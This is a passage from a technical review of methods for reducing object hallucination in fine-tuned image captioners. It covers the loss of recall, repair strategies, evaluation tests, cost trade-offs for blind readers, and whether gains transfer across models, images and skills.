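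The missing objects are mostly ones the original mentions late. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR left out 3 to 7 percent of the real objects in the first third of the original's list and 36 to 51 percent of those in the last third.

Making these captioners continue brought back few of the lost objects, so the problem is not merely that they stop too soon. Lowering the end marker's score by up to 10 lengthened CHAIR-DPO's captions from 78 to 117 words but recovered 9 percent of the lost recall. The same change recovered 4 percent for CSR and 2 percent for RLAIF-V. Between 94 and 96 percent of the added object mentions repeated a kind of object already in the caption. For example, one RLAIF-V caption already named a person, a tie and a cake, and the added sentence described the bride and groom enjoying their cake.

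The original model's captions of the same images name about half the objects that the fine-tuned captioners miss. Fine-tuning has changed which objects the captioner mentions as well as when it stops, so raising the token limit or asking for more words is unlikely to solve the problem.

### A captioner trained on short captions

The effect on length is clearer in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*. The paper's method trains a low-rank adapter on 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 attention heads, the components that control how strongly each token draws on the others. It chooses heads whose attention to the image drops around hallucinated words and whose removal most affects the probability of those words. A second part of the method needs no training and penalises object words during generation when the chosen heads' attention to the image is low.

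| Version | CHAIR-s | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0% | 61 |
| Penalty only | 31.0% | 62 |
| Adapter only | 26.5% | 28 |
| Both | 23.0% | 30 |

Recall on the 400 test images fell from 0.78 to 0.70 with both parts. The adapter accounts for the shorter captions. Its training pairs use a short human caption from COCO as the chosen response and the model's own hallucinated caption as the rejected one, so they have the length bias that Khayatan and colleagues found in their one-sided pairs.

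Training 32 random heads in the same way left CHAIR-s at 40 percent on a separate set of 200 images, while training the chosen heads lowered it to 10 percent. The choice of heads matters, but the chosen heads may be the ones that make captions short. Captions still differ in length under a 64-token limit, at 50 words for the original model and 28 for the trained version. The paper states that it lacks a fully length-matched test with human ratings. A comparison at equal recall would also be useful.

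### Coverage loss without training

Methods that change only how the captioner generates text have the same weakness. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them on three older captioners. Hallucination and recall tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR. Two methods reduced hallucination without losing recall, but none clearly improved both.

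Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, also found that existing methods raised precision but lowered recall. One of these methods strengthens attention to all image patches. In 3,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5, this made the model's attention shift less between parts of the picture, which would explain why it named fewer objects. Their own method, SPARC, strengthens only the patches whose attention has just risen above its recent average. They report that this improves both precision and recall. SPARC's success shows that the trade-off is avoidable in principle, but because SPARC changes no weights, it doesn't show how to avoid the trade-off in fine-tuning.

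### Bringing the missing objects back

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* proposes a repair that uses the original captioner and needs no further training:

1. The original and the fine-tuned captioner both describe the image.
2. Software lists the kinds of object that only the original names.
3. It looks up the probability that the original gave to the first token of each object's first mention.
4. If that probability is above a threshold, the software adds a sentence such as "There is also a truck in the image" to the fine-tuned captioner's text.

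The threshold for RLAIF-V was a probability of about 0.28. The table shows the results on 500 COCO images that were not used to set the thresholds. "False" is the share of distinct objects in the captions that are absent from the image, so repeated mentions don't affect it. All figures are percentages.

| Captioner | False before repair | False after repair | Recall after repair | Added objects that were real |
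|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.9 | – | 80.1 (no repair) | – |
| RLAIF-V | 8.4 | 21.6 | 79.2 | 44.8 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 7.6 | 25.0 | 79.5 | 41.4 |
| CSR | 12.2 | 25.8 | 79.7 | 44.6 |

The repair restores nearly all the recall, but also most of the hallucination, because more than half of the added objects are wrong. For one picture, it adds a truck that is there, and a car and a fire hydrant that aren't. At equal recall, repaired RLAIF-V captions are 3.1 points better than shortened captions from the original model, while repaired captions from CHAIR-DPO and CSR are no better. A higher threshold that restores about half the lost recall works better, giving leads of 5.4 points for RLAIF-V and 4.4 for CHAIR-DPO.

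The method also needs a second caption for every image, and the added sentences are formulaic. The experiments cover only objects, one family of captioners and one prompt. Because the added objects have low precision, checking each one with a detector or a judge before adding it might help.

Another option is to prevent the loss of detail during training. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on 5,000 COCO images. They used a vision-language model to label every image for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object, and checked samples by hand. Training with GRPO on these labels cut the average number of facts in a detailed caption from 41.6 to 31.7, and a variant called DAPO cut it to 24.3.

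They attribute the loss partly to GRPO giving every token in a caption the same advantage, so that one invented object also discourages the correct statements around it. Their method, SCAPO, scores each part of a sentence separately:

- If the part names any absent object, it gets a penalty.
- If it names only real objects, it gets a reward, mainly for those that the caption hasn't mentioned before.
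- If it names none of the 160 kinds of object, it gets a small penalty, which discourages filler.

On AMBER, SCAPO raised coverage from 64.0 to 73.2 percent, while the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image barely changed, from 4.9 to 4.8 percent. On COCO images, measured with the 160 labels, coverage rose from 50.5 to 69.6 percent and the share of absent objects fell from 11.8 to 9.4 percent. The captions therefore covered more objects without becoming less accurate, although hallucination fell only modestly. One weakness is that a correct phrase about an unlisted object, or about the text on a sign, gets the same penalty as filler.

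### When a false detail costs more than a missing one

Losing some coverage can be a good trade. Suppose leaving out a real object costs 1 and naming an absent one costs k. If an object has a probability p of being there, naming it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × k and leaving it out has an expected cost of p, so the captioner should name it only if

p > k / (1 + k).

Adding objects improves a caption on balance only if more than 50 percent of them are real when a false object counts as much as a missing one (k = 1), or more than 80 percent when it counts four times as much (k = 4). Since 41 to 45 percent of the objects the repair added were real, adding them helps only if a false object counts less than about 0.7 to 0.8 times as much as a missing one.

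By the same calculation, the trained captioners RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR all improve on the original for a reader who minds false objects as much as missing ones. The COCO results imply that the original's captions each name about 2.4 kinds of object that are in the image and 0.85 that are not, compared with 2.0 and 0.16 for RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V's training therefore removed almost two false objects for each real one it lost. For CHAIR-DPO and CSR the ratio was about 1.5 to 1. Early stopping could provide much of this benefit, however.

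For blind readers, k may well be high because they often can't check the caption. In interviews for *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017), six blind or visually impaired people read tweets with automatic captions. The researchers warned them that some captions would be wrong. One caption described a photo of Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage as a man doing a skateboard trick. A participant invented a reason why the skateboarder would fit the tweet and said she would probably have shared it.

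Small errors can escape notice too. Participants in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) found only half of the mistakes on average, and *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) points out that a single wrong number is hard to detect in a long, otherwise correct description. The stakes also vary by task. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) would double-check anything about medicine, but participants often blamed their own camera work for less serious errors.

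Other evidence suggests that omissions matter a great deal. In a survey of blind and low-vision users about product captions, *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) found that the most commonly reported error was an accurate caption that lacked critical information. That doesn't establish whether omissions do more harm than false details, and people may report omissions more often partly because they are easier to notice. Someone who wants to know a soup's flavour can tell when the caption doesn't give it, but may not realise when the caption gives the wrong one.

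Readers can also ask about a missing detail if the captioner is part of a chat system. Participants in the diary study *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) asked follow-up questions in 68 percent of entries, often to get less prominent details or the exact text of a label. However, the system was less reliable in these conversations than in its initial descriptions. Readers can't ask questions about a caption stored as alt text on a web page, so omissions do more harm there.

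A developer should therefore choose k for the intended use, preferably by asking the people who will read the captions. For any k, the fine-tuned captioner still has to perform better than early stopping, which uses far fewer resources.

### Repetition, hedging and vague words

A captioner can also improve its CHAIR-i without leaving anything out, by repeating correct objects. Counting each kind of object once per caption reveals this. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* made HA-DPO write longer captions until its recall matched the original model's. Its CHAIR-i was then 1.7 points better than the original's, but its share of distinct objects that were false was 1.2 points worse, a difference that could be chance. Repeats made up 83 percent of its object mentions, compared with 60 percent before.

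Hedging is harder to judge because some of it is useful. In an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people, MacLeod and colleagues found that wording that stressed the chance of error made readers more likely to doubt a caption when it didn't fit the tweet. A hedge should therefore indicate that a claim is less likely to be correct. Developers can test this by comparing the accuracy of hedged and unhedged claims. If "possibly a dog" is correct as often as "a dog", the captioner's hedges don't reflect its real uncertainty.

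Vague wording can make a claim impossible to check. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the data company DatologyAI calculates precision with a judge that excludes unverifiable claims, such as remarks about mood. That is reasonable for a single comparison, but a captioner with 5 correct claims and 15 unverifiable ones would score 100 percent, so the share of excluded claims should appear next to the precision. A developer can also count how often vague nouns like "vehicle", "animal" and "item" replace a correct, more specific word in the original caption.

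Vagueness may also affect trust. Most blind participants in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) trusted descriptions more when they contained specific details, although some trusted them less. Specific details can therefore make a false caption more convincing, so they need to be correct.

### A test for a fine-tuned captioner

The following test needs only the two captioners, images with object labels, and a few hours of human reading:

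1. **Caption the same images.** Use at least 500 images that played no part in training, with the same prompt, token limit and greedy decoding for both captioners. Save the original's probabilities for the end marker and the most likely other token at each step.
2. **Compare at equal recall.** Choose the end-marker bias on half of the images and compare the captioners on the other half, then swap the halves. Report CHAIR-i, CHAIR-s and the share of distinct objects that are false, with margins from resampling whole images.
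3. **Try a shorter prompt.** Asking the original to describe the image "briefly" gave a lower hallucination rate on AMBER than early stopping at the same coverage. A fine-tuned captioner that beats early stopping may still lose to a better prompt.
4. **Count distinct objects.** Report the number of real and absent kinds of object per caption, the share of mentions that are repeats, and the number of words. If the fine-tuned captioner has lost recall, make it write longer captions and check whether the new text names anything new.
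5. **Set a minimum for recall.** *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) considers only settings that keep at least 95 percent of the original's recall. In the COCO comparison above, the minimum would be 76.5 percent, and all four models would fail, HA-DPO only narrowly.
6. **Read a sample.** Show people 100 images with both captions in random order, without revealing which captioner wrote which. Have them mark false statements, true details that only one caption contains, needless hedges and vague words.

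The human reading also reveals mistakes in the scoring software. CHAIR's standard code turns "bus" into "bu" and then fails to count it. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that CHAIR often mistakes the colour orange for a fruit that isn't in the image, which especially affects Qwen3-VL-8B because it describes many colours. Fine-tuning that made the model mention fewer colours would improve its CHAIR score even if it named the same objects.

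A sample of 100 images can reveal only fairly large differences. If 20 images have a false statement only in the original model's caption and 8 only in the new model's, the improvement is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. Even when the difference in errors is too small to confirm, the readers' list of lost details is useful because it shows which kinds of object the next round of training needs to restore to the captions.

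## Whether the gains carry over to other models and images

Papers often say that a training method "generalises", which can mean any of four results, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others. The method may work when someone reruns it on another captioner. Caption pairs or a reward model made for one captioner may help to train another. A fine-tuned captioner may hallucinate less on images unlike those it trained on. Finally, it may keep its other skills, such as answering questions.

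### Rerunning a recipe on another captioner

Ye and colleagues trained five LLaVA models with FeedQuill, which uses one reward for accuracy and one for detail. The table gives the models' scores on DeCapBench and on mmHal-V, a hallucination test that uses questions, before and after training. Higher is better on both.

| Captioner | DeCapBench before | DeCapBench after | mmHal-V before | mmHal-V after |
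|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.5 | 34.5 | 1.85 | 2.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 25.6 | 37.7 | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 35.7 | 52.7 | 2.58 | 2.93 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 36.3 | 53.3 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 43.5 | 55.7 | 2.94 | 3.10 |

DeCapBench scores rose by 10 to 17 points on every model, and the stronger models gained at least as much as the weakest. But the benchmark combines accuracy with detail and gives credit for padding, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from fewer hallucinations. On mmHal-V, LLaVA-OneVision gained only 0.16. Ye and colleagues describe the change on LLaVA-1.5-7B as a 40.5 percent reduction in hallucinations, but 40.5 percent is the increase in its score, from 1.85 to 2.60. They report CHAIR only for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and all five captioning models belong to one family.

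*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, from June 2026, tests a wider range of captioners. Its method, ViPSy, makes new caption pairs for each one:

1. The captioner writes eight captions of an image, and an image generator turns each caption into a new picture.
2. A judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each new picture with the original and lists what both show. It then merges the eight lists into one.
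3. The captioner writes eight more captions with this list in its prompt, and the judge picks the best and the worst.
4. DPO trains the captioner on the resulting pair, without the list.

If a caption invents a chair, the chair appears in the generated picture but not in the original, so the list should exclude it. About 7,000 pairs from Visual Genome images were enough to train LLaVA-1.5. The table shows the percentage of responses that mention an object absent from the image.

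| Captioner | Object HalBench before | Object HalBench after | AMBER before | AMBER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.3 | 4.0 | 36.8 | 9.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.6 | 2.6 | 28.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.0 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 23.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 11.6 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.3 | 7.3 | 24.6 | 17.3 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.6 | 5.0 | 38.8 | 29.4 |

Every captioner improved on both benchmarks, but the four newer ones improved far less. On Object HalBench, their gains are between two and six responses out of 300, too few to confirm an improvement in any single model. On AMBER, which has 1,004 images, the improvements for InternVL3.5 and Kimi-VL are clearly larger than the margin of error, while those for Qwen2.5-VL and mPLUG-Owl3 are not. SENTINEL showed the same pattern, with a large drop in CHAIR-s on LLaVA-1.5 and small drops on two Qwen models.

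Having fewer errors left to remove could explain the newer captioners' smaller gains on Object HalBench, where some of the remaining "errors" are probably real objects that the annotators missed. It doesn't explain the results on AMBER, where Kimi-VL started with more hallucinated captions than LLaVA-1.5-7B and still ended with three times as many. LLaVA-1.5 may have improved so much partly because it learned to describe less, but the experiments don't report coverage or caption length, so it is impossible to tell. On these scores alone, the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, would look better than every fine-tuned newer captioner except mPLUG-Owl3. It is hard to believe that its captions are better overall.

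The mPLUG-Owl3 figures also suggest that its captions are shorter than the other models'. Dividing AMBER's CHAIR score by the share of captions with an absent object gives the average share of absent objects in those captions. For mPLUG-Owl3 before training, this is 5.4/8.3, or 65 percent, compared with 15 to 19 percent for the other three newer models. A caption in which most of the objects are wrong probably names only one or two, so mPLUG-Owl3's AMBER rate may be low just because its captions are very short.

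Chance also matters more when gains are small. Over five runs of ViPSy on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AMBER rate had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the variation is similar on Qwen2.5-VL, its 3-point gain is only about twice the standard deviation. A developer with a current captioner can therefore expect a much smaller gain than papers report for LLaVA-1.5, and may need several training runs to measure it.

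### Training on another captioner's captions

Making new pairs for each captioner takes time, so reusing existing ones would be convenient. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* tests this on LLaVA-1.5-7B by having other models write the captions from which the judge picks the pairs, keeping the rest of the method the same. The figures are again the percentage of responses that mention an object absent from the image.

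| Source of the caption pairs | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.3 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.6 | 18.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 4.0 | 9.6 |

Captions from stronger models gave LLaVA-1.5 only 41 to 67 percent of the improvement that its own captions did. The paper attributes this to DPO working best on-policy, with text the captioner could have written. Two other causes could contribute. GPT-5 mini makes different mistakes from LLaVA-1.5, so its rejected captions contain few of the errors that LLaVA-1.5 needs to unlearn. And the worst of eight captions from a strong model may be nearly as accurate as the best, which would weaken the contrast between them. Counting the errors in the rejected captions from each source would help separate these causes.

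Which model writes the first set of captions, the ones used to generate images, matters much less. The Object HalBench rate was also 4.0 percent when Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote them, and 6.6 percent when GPT-5 mini did. So a stronger model can help identify what is in an image, as long as the captioner writes its own training text.

Khayatan and colleagues swapped training data between two captioners, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Each model had generated its own set of response pairs for HalluVL-DPO, and the researchers trained each on the other's set. They measured the effect on HalluScope, mainly with questions worded as if an absent object were present. Qwen2-VL answered 58 percent of these correctly before training, 72 percent after training on LLaVA's data, and 80 to 83 percent after training on its own data, depending on whether training weighted the pairs. LLaVA's data therefore produced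 somewhat more than half the gain that Qwen2-VL's own data did. After training on LLaVA's data, Qwen2-VL's average accuracy on questions about whether an object is present fell from 93 to 91 percent.

In the opposite direction, Qwen2-VL's data improved LLaVA's answers to presupposition questions more strongly, but LLaVA became worse at recognising which objects are present. The experiment tested the models only on questions, though 30 percent of the training data consists of image descriptions, so it doesn't show whether swapping data would reduce errors in captions.

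There is some evidence about captions from a third model. Khayatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the pairs from its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, using the weighted loss. The table includes Qwen2-VL trained on the same kind of data for comparison. All figures are percentages, and a lower CHAIR-s is better.

| Captioner | CHAIR-s before | CHAIR-s after | Presupposition questions before | Presupposition questions after |
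|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, own pairs | 37.8 | 19.4 | 58.0 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pairs from Qwen2-VL | 28.6 | 24.9 | 64.4 | 75.3 |

The benchmark has 6,000 questions, enough to show clearly that the gain on questions carried over. The 3.7-point drop in CHAIR-s is within the margin of error for separate samples of 500 images. Qwen2.5-VL also became too sceptical in some cases. On CP-Bench, another test of presuppositions, it rejected 52 percent of false presuppositions, up from 29 percent, but accepted only 76 percent of true ones, down from 82 percent.

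Qwen2.5-VL made fewer errors to begin with, and recipes generally help newer models less, so the small caption gain should not be attributed entirely to the borrowed pairs. Measuring how much borrowing reduced the gain would require also training Qwen2.5-VL on its own pairs, which Khayatan and colleagues did not do.

### Reward models outside their own data

The reward models that Ye and colleagues trained on existing sets of pairs mostly did not carry over, though one might expect them to do so more easily because they score captions instead of supplying text to imitate. The table covers the five sets discussed earlier and a sixth, STIC, which contains pairs made by altering images and prompts. Figures are percentages, and guessing would give 50.

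| Trained on | Own held-out pairs | Average on the other five sets | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | 93.5 | 50.3 | 23.7, on POVID |
| RLHF-V | 94.7 | 54.7 | 30.7, on POVID |
| POVID | 99.5 | 46.9 | 30.6, on RLHF-V |
| CSR | 87.5 | 50.0 | 23.6, on STIC |
| RLAIF-V | 68.1 | 63.8 | 49.5, on RLHF-V |
| STIC | 99.9 | 45.6 | 26.8, on POVID |

Five of the six reward models scored between 87.5 and 99.9 percent on pairs like those they trained on, but averaged 46 to 55 percent on the other sets. RLAIF-V's reward model had by far the lowest score on its own data but the best average on the other sets.

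The CSR model was right about only 23.6 percent of STIC's pairs, so reversing all its choices would make it right about 76.4 percent. It must have learned some feature that also distinguishes the two responses in STIC, but there the feature usually belongs to the worse one. For POVID and RLHF-V, whose edits go in opposite directions, edited wording is a likely candidate for this kind of feature. Reinforcement learning with a reward model that scores well below 50 percent could make captions worse, whereas a random reward would mostly add noise.

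Scores near 50 percent are ambiguous. The learned feature may be missing from the other set, so that the model is guessing, or it may be present but favour the better response in half of the pairs and the worse one in the other half. For example, a model that always prefers the shorter caption would score 50 percent without guessing on a set in which the shorter caption is better half of the time.

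FeedQuill's reward model did better on the same six sets, none of which it had trained on. It averaged 71.3 percent with 10,000 training pairs and 75.2 percent with the full training set. But its score on CSR's pairs fell from 59.7 percent to 55.2 percent, close to chance, with the full set.

The captions behind the FeedQuill pairs came from several models, and which captions helped more depended on the benchmark. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, reward models trained on other models' captions raised DeCapBench scores much more than those trained on its own captions. On mmHal-V, its own captions helped more, raising the score from 2.33 to 2.74, compared with 2.53 for other models' captions and 2.83 for both together. Other models' captions plausibly teach the reward model what a fuller description contains, while the captioner's own captions teach it which mistakes to detect.

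The paper uses the 7B model's scores as the baseline for this experiment on the 13B model, which makes the gains look larger than they were. On LLaVA-W, a test of open-ended conversation about images, the 13B model started at 72.8, not the 7B model's 65.3. Using both kinds of caption added 5.5 points instead of 13, and using only other models' captions lowered the score to 71.5. The "other models" were LLaVA-1.5-7B and two versions of LLaVA-1.6, all closely related to the captioner, so captions from an unrelated model might be less useful.

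Gunjal and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They trained their M-HalDetect classifier on InstructBLIP's captions, but it also helped pick more accurate captions from mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA. However, choosing among finished captions is a less demanding test of a reward model than reinforcement learning, where the captioner can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

A developer who wants to reuse a reward model can check it with two sets of 100 caption pairs. For example, the more accurate caption could always be the longer one in the first set and the shorter one in the second. A reward model that picks the more accurate caption in 90 percent of pairs in one set but only 30 percent in the other is relying on length. The same check works when the feature being tested is whether a caption was edited.

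### Images unlike the training photographs

Most tests of fine-tuned captioners use everyday photographs, the same kind of image the captioners were trained on. COCO, Visual Genome and AMBER differ in their annotations and in how crowded the scenes are, but improvement on all three does not show that a captioner can describe a chart, a medical scan or a painting more accurately.

There are reasons to doubt that the gains would carry over to other kinds of images. Wang and colleagues found in *DetailVerifyBench* that the most common errors are misread text in captions of screenshots and charts, and wrong spatial relations in captions of film posters. Training pairs that teach a captioner not to invent a chair in a kitchen don't address either error. Wording habits learned from one kind of image may also cause errors on another. A captioner that has learned not to mention bystanders will also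 leave them out when captioning film posters, which may well show a crowd.

HalluVL-DPO provides the clearest result on whether gains carry over to a different type of image, although Khayatan and colleagues don't present it that way. Its training images were all generated by Stable Diffusion 3 from rewritten web captions, while the tests used real COCO photographs. With the unweighted loss, CHAIR-s on these photographs fell from 53.0 to 12.0 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 37.8 to 23.4 percent for Qwen2-VL-7B. Training on generated images can therefore reduce hallucination in captions of real ones, which is useful for developers who can't license suitable photographs. But the generated images were meant to look like photographs of ordinary scenes, so the two types differ less than they may seem to. Khayatan and colleagues don't report how many real objects the new captions cover. They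 suggest mixing real and generated images in future work.

FeedQuill's results on VizWiz offer some evidence on whether the gains carry over to lower-quality photographs. VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about pictures they took themselves, which are often blurred or badly framed. After the models were trained on captions of images from COCO and other public collections, accuracy rose by 5.2 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 3.2 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 5.8 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 6.2 for LLaVA-1.6-13B, but by only 0.4 for LLaVA-OneVision.

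These gains probably don't reflect better captions. When Ye and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on HA-DPO's pairs, its VizWiz accuracy rose by 4.1 points, although its CHAIR-s got slightly worse. With RLAIF-V's pairs, CHAIR-s improved sharply, but VizWiz accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. Many VizWiz questions can't be answered from the photo, so a model can raise its accuracy just by saying so more often.

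In *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift*, Xu (2026) uses "distribution shift" to mean a change from easy to hard training questions, not from one kind of image to another. Xu trained a model based on Llama 3 70B in two stages. The first was supervised training on a large set of ordinary tasks, such as recognising objects and reading text. For the second, Xu made some of those examples harder, with partly hidden objects, ambiguous positions or questions about things that aren't there, then used DPO to train the model on 50,000 to 120,000 pairs in which the rejected answer contained a subtle error.

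Three AI judges compared the model's answers before and after training on about 839 questions about indoor and outdoor scenes, food, landscapes and plants.

| Judge | Preferred the original | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.6% | 37.8% |

The judges called most of the remaining comparisons a tie. When they had a preference, they chose the trained model 54 to 57 percent of the time, which is more than chance would explain, but not by much. They judged whole answers instead of counting hallucinations, and training had made the answers longer and more detailed, which may have influenced their choices. A few test images were in a watercolour-like style, which was a real change of image type, but Xu doesn't report results for them separately.

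There is little evidence on whether the gains carry over to images unlike the training photographs. None of these experiments measures how often a captioner fine-tuned on everyday photographs makes false statements about documents, drawings or scans. The ViPSy paper lists specialised domains among the areas it leaves largely unexplored.

A developer can test whether the gains carry over to a particular application at moderate cost. The test needs a few hundred images from the intended domain, captions from both the original and the fine-tuned captioner, and people or a judge model whose accuracy has been checked to mark false claims and missing details. Both captioners should describe the same images, because with separate samples of 200 images each and errors in about 30 percent of captions, the margin of error on the difference would be 9 percentage points. CHAIR scores would be meaningless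 here because most of the content lies outside its 80 categories.

### Yes-or-no questions and false premises

One might expect a captioner that stops naming absent objects to also deny their presence when asked. Khayatan and colleagues tested released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with either SENTINEL, which compares single sentences, or OPA-DPO, which uses corrected responses. The last row shows their own method, whose training data includes questions like those in the test. The middle columns show accuracy on HalluScope, and all figures are percentages.

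| Training | CHAIR-s | Present object | Plausible absent object | Absent object taken for granted | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 94.9 | 58.5 | 5.9 | 87.6 |
| SENTINEL | 9.0 | 92.1 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 86.8 |
| OPA-DPO | 10.2 | 85.6 | 77.2 | 15.9 | 84.3 |
| HalluVL-DPO | 12.0 | 87.4 | 76.5 | 83.5 | 86.6 |

SENTINEL removed most of the invented objects from captions but did not improve answers to questions that assume an absent object is present. For example, the model no longer mentions a nonexistent baseball cap in its caption, but it still describes the cap's logo when asked about it. HalluVL-DPO, which was trained on such questions, answers most of them correctly.

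On yes-or-no questions, all three methods made the model better at rejecting plausible objects that were absent from the image and worse at confirming objects that were present. This is partly a general shift towards answering "no", which fits the finding that changing how often the original model answers "yes" reproduces the accuracy of several preference-trained captioners on POPE, a set of 9,000 questions about COCO photographs. POPE scores fell slightly in every case. SENTINEL left the POPE scores of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL almost unchanged.

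Khayatan and colleagues found a similar lack of transfer within their own training data. They removed one type of question at a time while keeping the total at 20,000 examples. Removing a type mainly hurt results on tests that use the same kind of question. But results were worse on every benchmark when they removed pairs in which the rejected answer gets an attribute of a real object wrong, such as the colour of the lights on a building.

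Training can also combine captions and questions directly. In *Ground What You See*, Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write a short plan and a caption before reasoning about a question and answering it. The model received one reward if a separate language model could answer the same question from the caption alone, and the usual reward if its own final answer was correct. This resembles CapRL, except that the caption only has to include the information needed to answer one question.

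| Version | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| No caption stage | 85.2% |
| Caption stage, no caption reward | 86.6% |
| Caption stage and caption reward | 88.7% |

The caption reward added 2.1 points, and accuracy on two tests of video understanding rose by about the same amount. All three versions share the other changes to the training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the captions fairly well. But it relies on single runs, and POPE has many questions about each of its 500 images, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 9,000 independent questions.

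The absolute scores are less impressive. Pan and colleagues measured 84.4 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training, but Khayatan and colleagues measured 88.3 percent for the same model, almost as high as Pan and colleagues' score after training. Differences in prompts or in how the software reads the answers could explain the gap. Training may therefore partly recover accuracy that the model already has under a different prompt. Pan and colleagues don't measure hallucination in the captions, so it is also unclear whether this training would make captions of whole images more accurate.

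### Other skills

A captioner that is also a general vision-language model can lose abilities when training concentrates on captions. *ClaimDiff-RL* shows how the size of this loss varies with the type of training. It reports results for Qwen3-VL-32B on five question-answering benchmarks, which include tests of reading text, real-world scenes and factual knowledge. The last column shows HRBench-4K, which uses high-resolution images. All figures are percentages.

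| Training | Average of five benchmarks | HRBench-4K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 74.5 |
| Supervised training on captions | 58.2 | 53.5 |
| Supervised, then relative reward | 63.5 | 66.5 |
| Supervised, then actor-only reward | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| Actor-only reward from the original model | 67.5 | 74.5 |

Supervised training on captions lowered the average by almost 9 points. Scores fell on all five benchmarks, but HRBench-4K alone accounts for about half of the total loss. The image encoder was frozen throughout, so the drop must come from changes in how the rest of the model uses the encoder's output or answers questions. The captions barely improved, with average F1 on the captioning benchmark, Capability, rising from 69.0 to 69.5 percent.

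Reinforcement learning after the supervised stage recovered part of the loss, and the relative reward recovered the most. Starting reinforcement learning from the original model avoided the loss. The average then rose by 0.6 points, which is too small to count as a real improvement without repeated runs.

These figures don't prove that supervised training is inherently more harmful, because the supervised stage used 200 times as many images as reinforcement learning did. A short supervised run might have done little damage, and mixing ordinary questions in with the captions would probably have reduced it further. Skipping the supervised stage also has a drawback, since the captioner trained directly from the original model hallucinated more than the one that had gone through supervised training first.

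Preference training usually has milder effects, but there are exceptions. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* reports that the RLAIF-V version of LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 42.4 percent on CV-Bench, a set of questions about positions, counts and depth, compared with 61.9 percent for the original. SENTINEL's version stayed at 61.9 percent and ViPSy's rose to 64.4. The RLAIF-V model may have stopped giving answers in the form that the scoring software expects. Its training seems unlikely to have destroyed its spatial vision, because its score on MMStar, a broad test of visual understanding, went from 33.4 to 34.0 percent. Reading 50 of its answers would show which explanation is right.

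ViPSy trains adapters in the image encoder as well as the language model, so the paper also tests the encoder by itself. Classifiers using the encoder's output and eight examples per class reached 60.0 percent on ImageNet, a standard object recognition test, up from 59.3. The score on a test of assigning image regions to objects rose from 34.7 to 35.9 percent. These small gains suggest that caption training can slightly improve what the encoder detects, not just the wording of captions.

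Stronger models seem to keep more of their general skills after fine-tuning. After HalluVL-DPO with the unweighted loss, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 38.0 to 34.5 on MM-Vet, a test of conversation about images, and from 1,493 to 1,360 on the perception part of the MME benchmark. Qwen2-VL's scores hardly changed, going from 64.6 to 65.7 on MM-Vet and from 1,702 to 1,697 on MME. Khayatan and colleagues suggest that a better model generates cleaner training pairs for itself and is less sensitive to fine-tuning. FeedQuill likewise changed LLaVA-OneVision's scores on most general benchmarks by no more than about a point.

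Developers who train low-rank adapters can avoid such losses by keeping the adapter separate from the original weights, loading it for captioning and switching it off for question answering. The model then answers questions exactly as it did before fine-tuning, so it still tends to accept false premises.
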